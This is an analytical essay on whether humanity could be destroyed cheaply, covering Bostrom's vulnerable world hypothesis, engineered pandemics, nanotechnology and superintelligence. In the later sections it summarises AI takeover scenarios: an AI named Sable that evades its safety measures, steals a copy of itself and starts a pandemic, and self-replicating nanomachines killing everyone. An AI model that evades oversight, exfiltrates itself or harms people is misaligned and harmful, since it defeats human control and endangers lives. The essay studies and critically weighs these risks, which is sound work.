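# Could Humanity Be Destroyed by Easy Means? Engineered Pandemics, Nanotechnology and the Fragility of Civilisation

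## What it would mean for extinction to be easy

Human extinction is the death of every human, or of so many that the survivors cannot sustain the species. Most writing on the subject concerns large causes such as asteroid impacts, nuclear arsenals and climate change. For about a quarter of a century, physicists, philosophers and computer scientists have also asked a narrower question, which is whether there is a cheap and simple way to kill everyone that a person, a small group or an advanced artificial intelligence could work out largely from existing scientific knowledge. Nobody is publicly known to have found one.

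The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Brief remarks on some of my creative interests*, explains why the answer matters anyway. Societies mostly let people invent things and deal with the trouble afterwards. That worked for the ozone hole, which governments addressed by treaty after scientists found the damage. Nielsen does not see how this approach could be enough if knowing how were all an individual needed to make a civilisation-threatening technology. The first accident might leave nobody able to learn from it. People who think such a technology will never turn up can be fairly content with existing institutions, but those who think it might turn up have to ask whether basic research should stay open and how much surveillance a free society should accept.

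### Extinction, catastrophe and collapse

People who disagree about how easily humanity could be destroyed are often answering different questions. A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity or does comparable damage. Civilisational collapse is the loss of large-scale order, industry and trade across most of the world. Either could happen without extinction, and a pandemic could kill hundreds of millions of people while states and markets continued to function, though badly.

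There is no universally accepted definition of a global catastrophic risk, as the Global Challenges Foundation notes in *Components of Global Catastrophic Risks*. Researchers have proposed thresholds of a tenth of the world's population, a quarter, and sometimes far less. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines the devastation of civilisation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He deliberately sets this threshold below extinction because he wants to know what would justify drastic measures, such as much heavier policing, and he thinks a disaster well short of extinction would. The threshold is sensible for that purpose, but 15 per cent of today's 8.2 billion people is about 1.2 billion, and their deaths would leave some seven billion alive.

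"Existential catastrophe" is an even broader term. Bostrom uses it for both extinction and the permanent ruin of humanity's future potential, so an unending worldwide dictatorship might qualify even if most people were still alive. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Hilary Greaves considers and rejects a simpler definition that counts only human extinction.

If a disease infected every person on Earth and killed 99.99 per cent of them, about 820,000 people would still be alive. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research institute RAND, makes the same point in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, and adds that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. If he is right, this disease would leave roughly two hundred times as many people as the species needs to recover.

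This calculation overstates the number of deaths because it assumes that the infection reaches everybody. If 5 per cent of people escaped exposure, 410 million would live however lethal the infection was. But 820,000 survivors would be scattered in small groups across every continent, without power or medicine, and some of those groups would die out. The calculation shows only that an extremely lethal disease would not necessarily end the species by itself.

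Nielsen tends to treat near-extinction and extinction together. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he asks whether some technology could end humanity or kill, say, more than 90 per cent of it. A 90 per cent loss would leave 820 million people, roughly the world's population in the mid-eighteenth century. He groups the two because a catastrophe of that size might set off wars, a breakdown of infrastructure or an ecological collapse that killed the rest. That is possible, but it is a further claim that needs its own evidence.

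### How the worry arose

The mathematician John von Neumann published an essay called "Can We Survive Technology?" in 1955, when the means of mass destruction belonged to governments. The best-known statement of the fear that private individuals might acquire them came in 2000.

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an article for the magazine Wired, Bill Joy (2000) described a prospect he called knowledge-enabled mass destruction. Joy was chief scientist at the computer maker Sun Microsystems and insisted that he was no enemy of technology. He observed that nuclear weapons had required rare raw materials and closely guarded information, at least for a time, and that biological and chemical weapons programmes had tended to be large undertakings. He predicted that genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) would require neither large facilities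 nor rare materials: "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them." He thought self-replication made the danger worse, because a bomb goes off only once, while a few organisms or machines that copy themselves can become very many.

"Alone" is the strongest word in Joy's sentence and the least well supported. People can know how to do something in a laboratory and still fail to get it to work, and nobody has yet built the self-replicating nanomachines he had in mind. His remark about replication has held up better, since living things do copy themselves.

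Three years later, the British cosmologist Martin Rees (2003) took this thought to its extreme in *A planet on the brink of oblivion*. If millions of people could each trigger a doomsday machine, one person's irrationality or mistake could kill everybody. But Rees thought this situation might be too unstable ever to arise, just as nobody can build a very high house of cards. Long before technology got that far, millions of people would be able to cause harm on the scale of the worst terrorist attacks, and society might corrode and regress under outrages it could not prevent. That outcome is much closer to collapse than to extinction, and a regressing society would presumably struggle to finish building doomsday machines.

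Even Rees's most famous sentence is easily caught up in the confusion between the collapse of civilisation and human extinction. *End of the world?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, quotes him putting the odds at "no better than fifty-fifty" that our present civilisation would survive the century. But the subtitle of the book it comes from, as given in Crispin Tickell's review, *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, is "The 50-50 Threat to Humanity's Survival", which refers to the whole species. Tickell doubted that the odds were so poor even for civilisation, and had more faith in human ingenuity once people recognise a problem.

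Bostrom's 2019 paper added definitions to the warnings of Joy and Rees. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless policing and global governance change greatly. He calls whether it is true an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), Nielsen uses the phrase "recipes for ruin" for simple, easily executed and nearly ungovernable ways to end humanity, or at least to do world-changing damage. The contrary view, which he calls the Friendly World Hypothesis, is that people are extremely unlikely ever to acquire capabilities that make the end of civilisation near-inevitable, even if the world stays as loosely governed as it is. A few months earlier, in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial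 Superintelligence* (2023), he had raised the possibility that a trivially easy recipe for ending humanity exists and that people are, luckily, too stupid to find it, while a superintelligence could. A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. Nielsen assumes that it could also act in the physical world, within the limits of physics, chemistry, biology and economics.

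### What "easy" can mean

Joy's phrase "knowledge alone" covers several kinds of ease without distinguishing them. A method might need little money, skill, time, or trial and error, or it might need only common materials or a few people. A method can be easy in one of these ways and practically impossible in another.

Nuclear weapons are the standard example. Nielsen calculates that the energy in a one-kilotonne explosion would cost on the order of $50,000 at wholesale electricity prices, but the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost more than $20 billion in today's money. The obstacle is obtaining several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to make. As of Bostrom's paper, only nine states had nuclear weapons. Bostrom thinks humanity was lucky that a bomb needs materials this hard to make. In 1930, nobody could have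 known whether a bomb would require a scarce material or a common one.

The number of people matters because each additional member of a plot has to be willing and has to keep quiet. Time matters because a long project gives the police longer to notice it. The need for trial and error gets less attention than it should. Someone who must fail many times before succeeding needs a place to work, fresh supplies and a good deal of luck to stay hidden. The actor may be able to test parts of a plan, but the claim that it will kill everyone has to rest on theory until the plan is carried out.

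The more harm a single success would do, the less easy a method has to be before it is alarming. Bostrom imagines a team of five semi-skilled people who need a year to make one small atomic bomb. Most cities would probably escape, and he doubts this would quite amount to a threat to civilisation. If the same team could make something in a year that killed billions, he would expect civilisation to fall within a few years, because a group somewhere would succeed. He also worries about the reverse case, in which a great many people can each destroy one city.

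That reverse case could wreck civilisation, but it would not obviously cause extinction. Even if hundreds of cities were ruined, everyone who lived outside them would be left. An easy route to extinction would almost have to involve either a single act whose effects spread without further help or an actor who could keep attacking long after the first strike.

Whether extinction is easy also depends on who is trying to cause it. A task that is trivial for a superintelligence that controls factories may be impossible for a gifted student with a credit card, and many arguments go wrong because one side is thinking of the student and the other of the superintelligence.

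### Five conditions for an easy route

For extinction to be easy in any of these senses, five things have to be true together.

1. **A means exists.** This is partly a matter of physical law and partly of how the world happens to be. Nielsen points out that whether a given molecule can cause a pandemic depends on the immune systems it meets.
2. **Someone can find it.** Billions of years of chance have not turned up a way to destroy everything, which is some comfort but less than it seems. Random processes explore only a minute fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, and a person who understands the subject can search where the danger is likely to lie.
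3. **A few actors can make it and use it.** At least one of them must also want to. Bostrom's name for those who would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves is the apocalyptic residual, and he thinks that in a large enough population it is never empty.
4. **It reaches everyone.** That includes people on remote islands, and people who shut themselves away once they see what is happening.
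5. **The survivors cannot recover.** Either too few remain, or they are too scattered, or something goes on killing them.

A route to extinction must meet all five conditions. Multiplying five separately estimated probabilities would be a mistake, however, because the conditions are not independent. Self-replication makes a weapon cheaper to produce and also helps it spread. An intellect capable of finding the means might also be capable of planning for the people it would otherwise miss.

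Those who think the world could be destroyed by easy means mainly defend the first three conditions. They argue that dangerous possibilities probably lie undiscovered in nature, that science will come across them, and that somebody will then use them. Bostrom sets his threshold at the death of 15 per cent of humanity, so his argument does not require the weapon to reach everyone or the survivors to fail to recover. A reader could therefore accept his whole argument and still consider extinction very improbable.

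Others expect a superintelligence to find a way. They can concede that no human will discover an easy method, since they claim that a much better mind would. On reach and recovery, they argue that the attacker would still be there afterwards. In the discussion under *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply to a study by Vermeer and his colleagues, one participant argues that an AI which had taken lasting control could pursue the survivors for as long as it liked. This is a serious point, but it gives up one of the senses of "easy". The killing would be simple because the AI would already be in control, and the difficulty would lie in gaining that control.

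Vermeer argues that killing everyone would be very hard, even for an AI, though he does not rule it out. His main objections are that humans are numerous, adaptable and spread across the planet, and that even after society began to collapse, somebody would have to take further action to kill those who remained. He also doubts that an attacker could easily get hold of the physical systems it would need. He and the people who fear superintelligence agree that the attacker would have to outlast the collapse. He thinks it plausible that someone could build an AI able to carry on without human support, perhaps without intending to.

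## The case that the world is vulnerable to cheap destruction

Bostrom makes the most developed argument that somebody will eventually find and use a cheap means of mass destruction. He compares human creativity to drawing balls from an urn, where each ball is a possible idea, discovery or invention. Most of the balls drawn have been white, meaning beneficial, and the rest have been various shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that destroys, invariably or by default, the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet. Bostrom credits luck, because he sees no sign that people have been especially careful about what they invent. He also points out that people cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it.

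European ships and weapons ruined many societies in the Americas and Australia that had no part in inventing them. Bostrom worries about a "black ball", an invention that would ruin every society, including the one that made it.

### Easy nukes

Bostrom's main illustration is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. On 12 September 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard read in the newspaper that Lord Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a bomb had needed only some glass, a metal object and a battery, rather than fissile material such as plutonium.

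In this version, Szilard sees the danger at once but can do very little about it. Few other physicists will agree to stop publishing unless he tells them why, and telling them spreads the secret. If he persuaded the American government to ban nuclear physics, the physicists who lost their jobs would wonder why, and some would guess correctly. Scientists in other countries would make the discovery for themselves. After the first few cities were destroyed, governments might try to confiscate the ingredients, but no modern country could get rid of all its glass and metal.

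Bostrom sketches two endings. In the one he calls optimistic, people abandon the cities and give up glass and electricity, while the police raid homes and execute offenders on the spot. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with home-made nuclear weapons until nobody can build another bomb. The survivors would still remember how to build them, and the danger would return as soon as their descendants could make sheet glass and generate electricity.

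The real world escaped this because fissile material happens to be scarce. Treaties and inspections have helped since, but they depend on that scarcity. Lack of knowledge has been a weaker barrier. Nielsen recalls that Ted Taylor, the leading American designer of nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee that he was unwilling to describe one method of building a bomb because it was too simple. At least two people later came up with plausible designs of their own. Nobody is known to have built one, and Nielsen suggests this may be because fissile material is hard to get.

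Nobody can work out how lucky this was, because a world with easy nuclear bombs would have different nuclear physics, and perhaps different stars and chemistry. The story is more convincing as an illustration of ignorance than of luck. Even near the end of the war, Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the American naval academy, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off, and said that he spoke "as an expert in explosives". Nielsen thinks his scepticism was natural, since it takes a good deal of modern physics to see why bringing together two inert lumps of metal should destroy a city.

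### What the hypothesis claims

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely, unless civilisation has moved far enough out of what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition".

That condition has three features. First, states have a limited capacity for preventive policing, so they cannot reliably stop an individual or small group from doing something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes. Second, the capacity for global governance is limited, so countries have no dependable way to solve shared problems when their vital interests are at stake. Third, people's motives vary widely. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few belong to the apocalyptic residual.

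The hypothesis contains the word "unless", so it could be true and civilisation could still survive. Bostrom's general remedy is to change policing through very extensive surveillance, and governance through institutions able to restrain states. He admits that he says almost nothing about the drawbacks of either change, and he leaves open whether the benefits would outweigh them.

Bostrom's threshold, the death of 15 per cent of humanity, would be a disaster without modern precedent. He notes that it is more than double the combined share killed by the two world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic. But it is far below extinction. Bostrom mentions a stricter version of the hypothesis, in which the outcome is an existential catastrophe, and then sets it aside, so it is a mistake to cite his paper as an argument that extinction is easy.

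The hypothesis also has no time limit. It would be true even if the destructive capability arrived only after another hundred thousand years of development, and in that case it would matter very little to anyone now living.

### Four kinds of vulnerability

Bostrom classes easy nukes as a Type-1 vulnerability, in which destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual is very likely to cause it. He describes three other types.

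In a Type-2a vulnerability, a few powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have a reason to do it. During the Cold War, each superpower had submarines that would survive a surprise attack and could retaliate. Bostrom imagines a world in which submarines were easy to track and missile launches were hard to detect. Whichever side struck first would have suffered relatively little harm, and each would have feared that the other was about to strike.

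In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many people each do something slightly harmful because they benefit from it, and the damage adds up without any such powerful actor. Bostrom's example is a world in which the climate is several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases, so ordinary driving and farming lead to 15 or 20 degrees of warming.

The last type is Type-0, in which a technology has a hidden flaw and people cause the disaster by accident. The example is a physics experiment that starts converting ordinary matter into an exotic form called strange matter until the planet is gone. Physicists have analysed this and found the chance negligible, but Bostrom points out that analyses can be wrong. The designers of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954, expected a yield of about 6 megatons but got 15, because they had assumed that one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb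 would contribute nothing. During the Second World War, physicists calculated that an atomic explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. They were right, although they wrote in 1946 that the calculation lacked a satisfactory experimental basis and needed further work.

Only some of these cases bear on whether destruction could be easy. A nuclear first strike requires a great power's arsenal, and runaway warming requires the cooperation of half the world. Either could make Bostrom's hypothesis true even if no small group had the means to cause such destruction. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) treats the hypothesis as roughly equivalent to the claim that there are simple recipes for ending humanity, but that claim is narrower and much stronger. The cases relevant to it are easy nukes and, perhaps, the accidental experiment.

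### The arithmetic of a few willing people

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an "apocalyptic residual", people who would cause mass destruction if they could and whom no punishment would deter. In today's population, that would be more than 8,200 people. Some would act out of hatred or revenge, others because of delusions, and a few just to see what happened. Nearly all of them lack the means to cause destruction on this scale, so the danger depends on how many people are both willing and able to do it.

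Suppose, for illustration, that a technology allows one person to devastate civilisation, and that each person able to use it has a 1 in 10 million chance of doing so in any given year. If 30,000 people can use it, the chance that at least one of them does so in a year is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^30,000, or about 0.3 per cent. If a million people can, the chance is about 9.5 per cent. Over a century, the risk is about 26 per cent with 30,000 people, and devastation is almost certain with a million. The risk therefore grows as the technology becomes easier to use, even if people become no more malevolent.

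These figures depend heavily on their assumptions. Nobody has measured the 1 in 10 million, and the calculation assumes that every attempt succeeds. If only one attempt in a hundred did, the yearly risk from a million people would fall from 9.5 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. The calculation also assumes that people with the necessary skills are equally likely to be murderous and that they decide independently. Years of scientific training might filter out some of the most disturbed people, although the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo recruited people with scientific expertise. Bostrom thinks that screening laboratory staff could help in the first few years, while a technology still needs specialists.

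He is less hopeful about reducing the number of people who want to destroy everything. He suggests that halving their number might reduce the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10 per cent. If one user is enough and thousands are willing, half of them are still more than enough. Halving would help only if the technology required a number of attackers between the old total and the new one.

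This estimate rests on a guess about how destructive an easy technology would be. Bostrom supposes that if a technology lets an average person kill at least a million people, the most that person could kill is about equally likely to be a million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone alive. Extinction would then have about a one in five chance. That is too high, because going from a billion deaths to 8.2 billion would be harder than the earlier steps, even though the increase is about tenfold each time. Some people are harder to kill than others, and the last few million would include people on remote islands and people who had seen what was coming and hidden.

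### Recipes for ruin

The arithmetic assumes that a technology of this kind is possible. Nielsen imagines asking an all-knowing oracle whether there is an easy recipe with which a bright teenager, given $10,000 and a month, could destroy the entire world without arousing suspicion. This separates whether such a recipe exists from who might discover it. Nielsen has asked many people such questions and found that their intuitions differ enormously. Many cannot conceive of such a recipe, while a fair number of scientists who take a long view of technology find it plausible, because they know how absurd fire or nuclear fission would once have sounded. He also warns that a compelling story isn't necessarily true.

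The fact that chance has not produced a recipe for destruction is weak evidence that nobody could design one, though it is a common argument that none is possible. Nielsen considers this argument in connection with Ice-9, a fictional form of water in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle*. Ice-9 is solid at room temperature and turns any liquid water it touches into more Ice-9, so a single crystal in the sea would freeze every ocean. The Earth's water has mixed for billions of years without forming Ice-9, so it is very unlikely to form by accident in the next thousand. This is little evidence about whether somebody could design it, because the number of ways to arrange water molecules grows exponentially with the number of molecules.

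Nielsen is right that this weakens the argument from chance. It gives no reason to believe in Ice-9, and he does not claim that it does. His nearest real example is the rise of oxygen about 2.4 billion years ago, when some bacteria evolved the kind of photosynthesis that releases it. The gas very probably poisoned much of the other life on Earth. These self-copying organisms transformed the whole planet, though far more slowly than Ice-9 would, and life continued.

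He also describes a planet whose inhabitants don't know they are in great danger. Its atmosphere is carbon dioxide, which puts out ordinary fires, and its sands are grains of magnesium with a thin protective coating. Nobody there has ever seen a fire. But magnesium burns hot enough to break down carbon dioxide and use the oxygen, so an intense spark and a little extra oxygen could start a blaze that spread across the sands and destroyed everything in its path. The inhabitants would find the idea ridiculous until they understood the chemistry, and then starting the fire would be trivial.

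Nielsen says that he has made only a few basic checks of the chemistry. A planet like this might also have to go for ages without lightning or a meteorite setting it alight, since a spark could arise by chance far more easily than Ice-9. A recipe would be most likely to stay hidden if it required an arrangement too intricate to arise by accident yet easy to make once somebody knew how, which is a more demanding combination than the magnesium planet suggests.

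Nielsen once thought that only the laws of physics and the level of technology determined whether recipes for ruin exist. He now thinks accidents of history matter too. If the Earth's atmosphere contained much more oxygen, fire might come close to being a recipe for ruin. Immune systems are another product of history, and some scientists fear that mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules, would evade them. Human precautions can also make a world less vulnerable, just as a fire brigade makes fire much less dangerous in a city.

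Nielsen doubts that scientists could learn the useful things and leave the dangerous ones alone, because deep understanding serves both. Quantum mechanics contributed to semiconductors and modern molecular biology, and also to nuclear weapons. In biology, people who learn how to reduce a harmful effect have often learned how to increase it. Nielsen concedes in a footnote to *Which Future?* that this is a rule of thumb, and that whether deeper understanding tends to produce more good or more harm is an empirical question. The rule gives a reason to expect new dangers to accompany new benefits, but it does not show that any of those dangers will be cheap to create or large enough to kill everyone.

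The evidence stays thin partly because the most direct proof that a recipe for ruin exists would be the recipe itself, and Nielsen thinks people should neither publish one nor try to work one out. That is sensible, but it means outsiders cannot easily tell whether someone who warns of such a recipe is responsibly withholding evidence or has none.

### A friendlier world

The opposing view, the Friendly World Hypothesis, is that technology is extremely unlikely ever to make the end of civilisation almost inevitable. Nielsen says he implicitly believed this for most of his life, and that many technology enthusiasts take it as obvious without offering an argument. He did not define it as the exact opposite of Bostrom's hypothesis, and both could be true. If cheap technology made the deaths of a billion or two people very likely but never threatened the rest, Bostrom would be right about devastation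 and the Friendly World Hypothesis might still hold.

The best evidence for a friendly world is the record so far. Societies have absorbed thousands of inventions and dealt with most of the problems that followed, and no invention has yet caused the 15 per cent loss that Bostrom uses as his threshold. The record is much weaker evidence about extinction, because only a civilisation that had never drawn an extinction-causing black ball could look back on it. That objection has little force for Bostrom's threshold, since a 15 per cent loss would leave survivors to write about it.

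By 2026, Nielsen had come to think it more useful to ask how vulnerable the world is at a given time than whether the hypothesis is true. On his account, the great powers in 1900 could cause enormous destruction but not threaten humanity's existence. By 1960 they plausibly could, by using a sizeable share of the world's resources. He thinks bioengineering has now plausibly put world-changing destruction within reach of smaller actors, at much lower cost.

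People often warn that small groups can do more and more harm with guns, germs or computer hacking. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) writes that he has yet to see a data series showing such a trend for any of them. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that one person working alone could kill no more people than someone could 2,000 years ago. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who plotted a standard index of weapon lethality. Total lethality rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb, but the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do.

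Kelly probably overstates his case, since a lone pilot can now kill everyone aboard an airliner. But the lack of a trend does count against the idea that technology in general has steadily made individuals more capable of mass destruction. It is much weaker evidence about whether a sudden discovery could do so. In the world of easy nukes, a graph of the harm done by small groups would have shown no sign of danger before the first city was destroyed.

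Hanson also repeats the lawyers' warning that bad cases make bad law. He argues that anyone who bases policy on an extreme and unlikely disaster that calls for more government should also consider the extreme and unlikely disasters that more government might cause, and he doubts that anyone can weigh one against the other. Bostrom partly agrees, saying that a bad ideology might take permanent control of a world government. Hanson's warning is a good reason to hesitate over the surveillance, but it doesn't affect whether there are black balls in the urn.

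The urn metaphor can also be criticised for making invention look like blind drawing, when in practice people choose what to study, often have some idea of where it will lead, and respond when it goes wrong. Bostrom accepts that the metaphor needs changing. He suggests that the balls might have textures that hint at their colour, and that elastic bands might connect some of them, so that pulling out one drags others along. Societies could then delay drawing suspicious balls and draw protective technologies first. But he also replaces the one careful person drawing from the urn with a crowd of prospectors reaching in at once. When enough people can each decide independently to do something, it is almost certain that at least one of them will.

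Nielsen thinks the best sceptical reply is that societies respond to problems as they arise. This worked for the ozone layer, and he expects it to keep working in the short term. But he argues that it depends on dangers arriving slowly enough for institutions to adapt, and the atomic bomb arrived too quickly for that.

Nielsen also makes a point that weakens Bostrom's urn argument. Bostrom says that if the urn contains a black ball, continued research will eventually reach it. Nielsen points out that the number of possible technologies grows so fast that humanity will never invent more than a tiny fraction of them, however long it tries. The urn may therefore contain black balls that nobody ever draws. For a recipe for ruin to be a threat, it would have to lie somewhere that scientists are likely to look, and a method that is easy to carry out may still be extremely hard to find. Bostrom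 regards his hypothesis as an open question, and neither man's argument shows how soon research would reach a black ball.

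## The case that a superintelligence would find a way

Bostrom and Nielsen are unsure whether human researchers would ever find a cheap means of destruction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks that an AI much cleverer than people would have little trouble finding one. His best-known statement of this is *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with at least the human range of abilities, will kill everyone. In 2025, he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the case to general readers in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

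Yudkowsky, unlike Bostrom, is talking specifically about extinction. He writes that if a powerful AGI left any survivors, he would consider the problem of controlling it solved. He and Soares do not suppose that the AI would hate anyone. As Soares put it on the podcast Clearer Thinking, if AIs don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". Whether an AI would develop such goals is a separate dispute from whether it could kill everyone.

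The argument that a superintelligence could find a way to destroy humanity has four steps. Human technology is far from the limits that physics sets. A much better reasoner could approach those limits in ways that people cannot see. It would need to find only one way that gave it overwhelming power. And people's failure to think of one isn't reassuring, because a novice can't foresee how a chess master will win either.

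### How much room is left

The first step is the best supported, because living things already do what engineers can't. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the book's online supplement, gives the example of algae, solar-powered factories about a thousandth of a millimetre wide. A population of them can double in less than a day. Evolution produced algae by accumulating accidental changes, nearly all of which had to be useful on their own, so it can't go back and redo a bad design. A giraffe's nerve from the brain to the throat, for example, runs all the way down the neck, loops round the main artery and comes back up, a length of about fifteen feet that an engineer would have avoided by moving the nerve. If a process this clumsy can produce algae, deliberate design should eventually be able to do much better.

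The supplement also recalls a 1959 lecture in which the physicist Richard Feynman calculated that all the information in the world's books would fit in a speck of material one two-hundredth of an inch wide. Engineers haven't managed that yet, but the storage element in a memory card, 0.6 millimetres across, now holds about a fifty-seventh as much. Feynman could estimate how much improvement was possible without knowing how engineers would achieve it. Yudkowsky and Soares reason similarly about superintelligence. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, they call the particular technologies in their book speculative, but think it easier to predict that a superintelligence's technology would come close to the physical limits.

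But developing memory cards took about sixty years and an enormous industry. We can know that a better technology is possible without knowing how long it will take to build, or whether someone could build it in secret. The supplement concedes that sceptics have often been right that a technology was further off than enthusiasts believed, though they tended to be wrong when they claimed it would never come. If people might switch an AI off before it finishes, its chance of success depends mostly on whether the work takes a month or thirty years.

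### What a better mind would add

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to be very quick. *AGI Ruin* begins with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying any human games. Within about a day, it surpassed everything people knew about the game. Yudkowsky concludes that AI will not stop at the human level just because people have nothing more to teach it.

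He also thinks that a better reasoner would need less evidence. The answer to a yes-or-no question can at best eliminate half the remaining possibilities, so twenty perfectly chosen questions could pick out one possibility from a million. He believes people fall far short of that limit. The supplement adds that a superintelligence could probably think at least 10,000 times faster than a person, which would fit about 27 years of thought into a day. It would sometimes have to wait for experiments, but *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* argues that it would find ways to need fewer.

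AlphaZero is good evidence that human ability is not a ceiling. It is weaker evidence about how fast an AI could invent things in the physical world, because the program had the exact rules of Go and could easily play millions of practice games. Yudkowsky himself says that a million failed attempts at building nanotechnology would be too expensive. He infers that any AI able to build it must have abilities that extend far beyond its training, which would make it hard to control. But the expense of failed attempts is also a reason to doubt that the Go result will carry over to physical invention.

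The third step, that one route is enough, comes with a comparison to flight. Inventors produced many aircraft designs that didn't work, but that didn't mean flight was impossible. This is a fair point about whether a route exists. But inventors could learn from their own crashes and other people's, then try again. An AI attacking humanity would have fewer chances to retry. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about destroying the world's AI chips, which nobody would get to try and fail at a thousand times "because people will notice". An AI could discard most of its bad plans by thinking them through, but only to the extent that thinking reliably predicts what will work.

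Yudkowsky and Soares emphasise how many routes there might be, but each route also consists of many steps. In their book's story, an AI called Sable evades its safety measures, steals a copy of itself, gains access to biological laboratories and starts a pandemic. The journalist Jakub Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, emphasises that many things have to go right along any one route, and that people could have stopped Sable at every obstacle it gets past. Better security at the AI company, for instance, might have prevented the theft.

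### Nanotechnology as a lower bound

Yudkowsky's usual example of a route is molecular nanotechnology, the proposed building of machines and materials by placing molecules one at a time. In his illustration, an AI designs proteins and gets people who don't know the proteins' purpose to make and combine them. The proteins form a crude factory, which builds better machinery out of stronger materials. Eventually this machinery produces microscopic machines that copy themselves using sunlight and air, spread through the atmosphere and kill everyone at the same moment.

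The example suits his argument because the machines would reach even the remotest islands, and a simultaneous attack would give nobody time to hide. Chemists and physicists disagree about whether anybody could build the machines.

Yudkowsky calls this story his "lower-bound model". He claims that a superintelligence could do at least this well, that this would be enough to kill everyone, and that whatever it actually did would be at least as effective. He isn't predicting that it would use nanotechnology, which he picks because researchers have calculated in some detail what such machines could do.

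Those calculations concern the finished machines. They don't show that a superintelligence could get from an ordinary laboratory to the first working one. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* acknowledges this gap in its supplement, which gives a "best guess" that a superintelligence could manage the step, on the grounds that the task is mostly one of thinking. That guess may be right, but the step has not been demonstrated, so the term "lower bound" makes the claim sound more secure than it is.

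### Predicting the winner but not the moves

A chess beginner can be confident of losing to a grandmaster without knowing how it will happen. A beginner who could predict all the grandmaster's moves could play just as well. Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity would be in the beginner's position against a superintelligence. In a passage that Kraus quotes, they compare the fight to "a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing down the firepower of a modern military", whose weapons the regiment could not have foreseen.

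This is a good answer to anyone who says that extinction is impossible because they can't think of a way to cause it. But people are confident in the grandmaster because they have seen many earlier games and know that skill can decide a game of chess. Skill doesn't decide every contest. A superintelligence could not beat a careful child at noughts and crosses, because correct play guarantees at least a draw. Even in chess, a grandmaster with only a king left can't win, because a lone king can't give checkmate.

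The world is surely more like chess than noughts and crosses, given how often science has surprised people. But the AI's starting resources also matter because, as Kraus says, intelligence is not the same as power. In the cavalry comparison, the modern army arrives with its weapons already made. A modern engineer who turned up alone in 1825 would know about machine guns but would have to persuade somebody to make the parts.

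Another difference is that chess ends at checkmate, often with several of the loser's pieces still on the board. An AI that had defeated humanity would cause extinction only if it went on to kill the people who were left, or did something else that happened to kill them.

### If the named route fails

In 2023, a computational physicist published a sceptical assessment of Yudkowsky's nanotechnology scenario, and readers argued online about how much a refutation would prove. One reader imagined that Alice keeps warning that a ship will sink because its boilers will explode. An expert explains that the boilers are fine. Alice says the ship will sink anyway, because it will hit a sandbar. She might be right, but the reader thought everyone should now trust her prediction somewhat less.

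Another reader replied that the warning had always been about sabotage. The boilers were one possible answer to people who kept asking how anybody could sabotage a ship, so ruling them out left the saboteur about as dangerous as before. The first side answered that people pick the clearest examples they can find. Confidence ought to fall if ten of those examples failed, so it ought to fall a little when one does.

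The side that wanted some loss of confidence is right, as a matter of probability. Confidence in the conclusion today must equal the average of what it would be after learning that the route works and what it would be after learning that it doesn't, weighted by the chance of each. So if learning that the route works would raise confidence, learning that it doesn't must lower it. Yudkowsky does count good news in his favour. He recalls that critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could work out the shapes into which proteins fold, and says he hears this less often since AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind program that predicts those shapes. If AlphaFold 2 strengthens his case, a serious obstacle elsewhere in the story must weaken it.

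How much ruling out one route lowers the total chance of success depends on how much that route contributed. Suppose ten independent routes each have a 20 per cent chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89 per cent, and ruling out one route lowers it only to 87 per cent. But if nanotechnology had a 60 per cent chance and the other nine had 5 per cent each, ruling out nanotechnology would cut the total from about 75 per cent to 37 per cent.

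These numbers are invented, and real routes would not be independent. Nanotechnology might fail because of a quirk of one material, which would not affect the other routes. But if it failed because making unfamiliar things always takes years of trial and error, nearly all the other routes would be less likely to work too.

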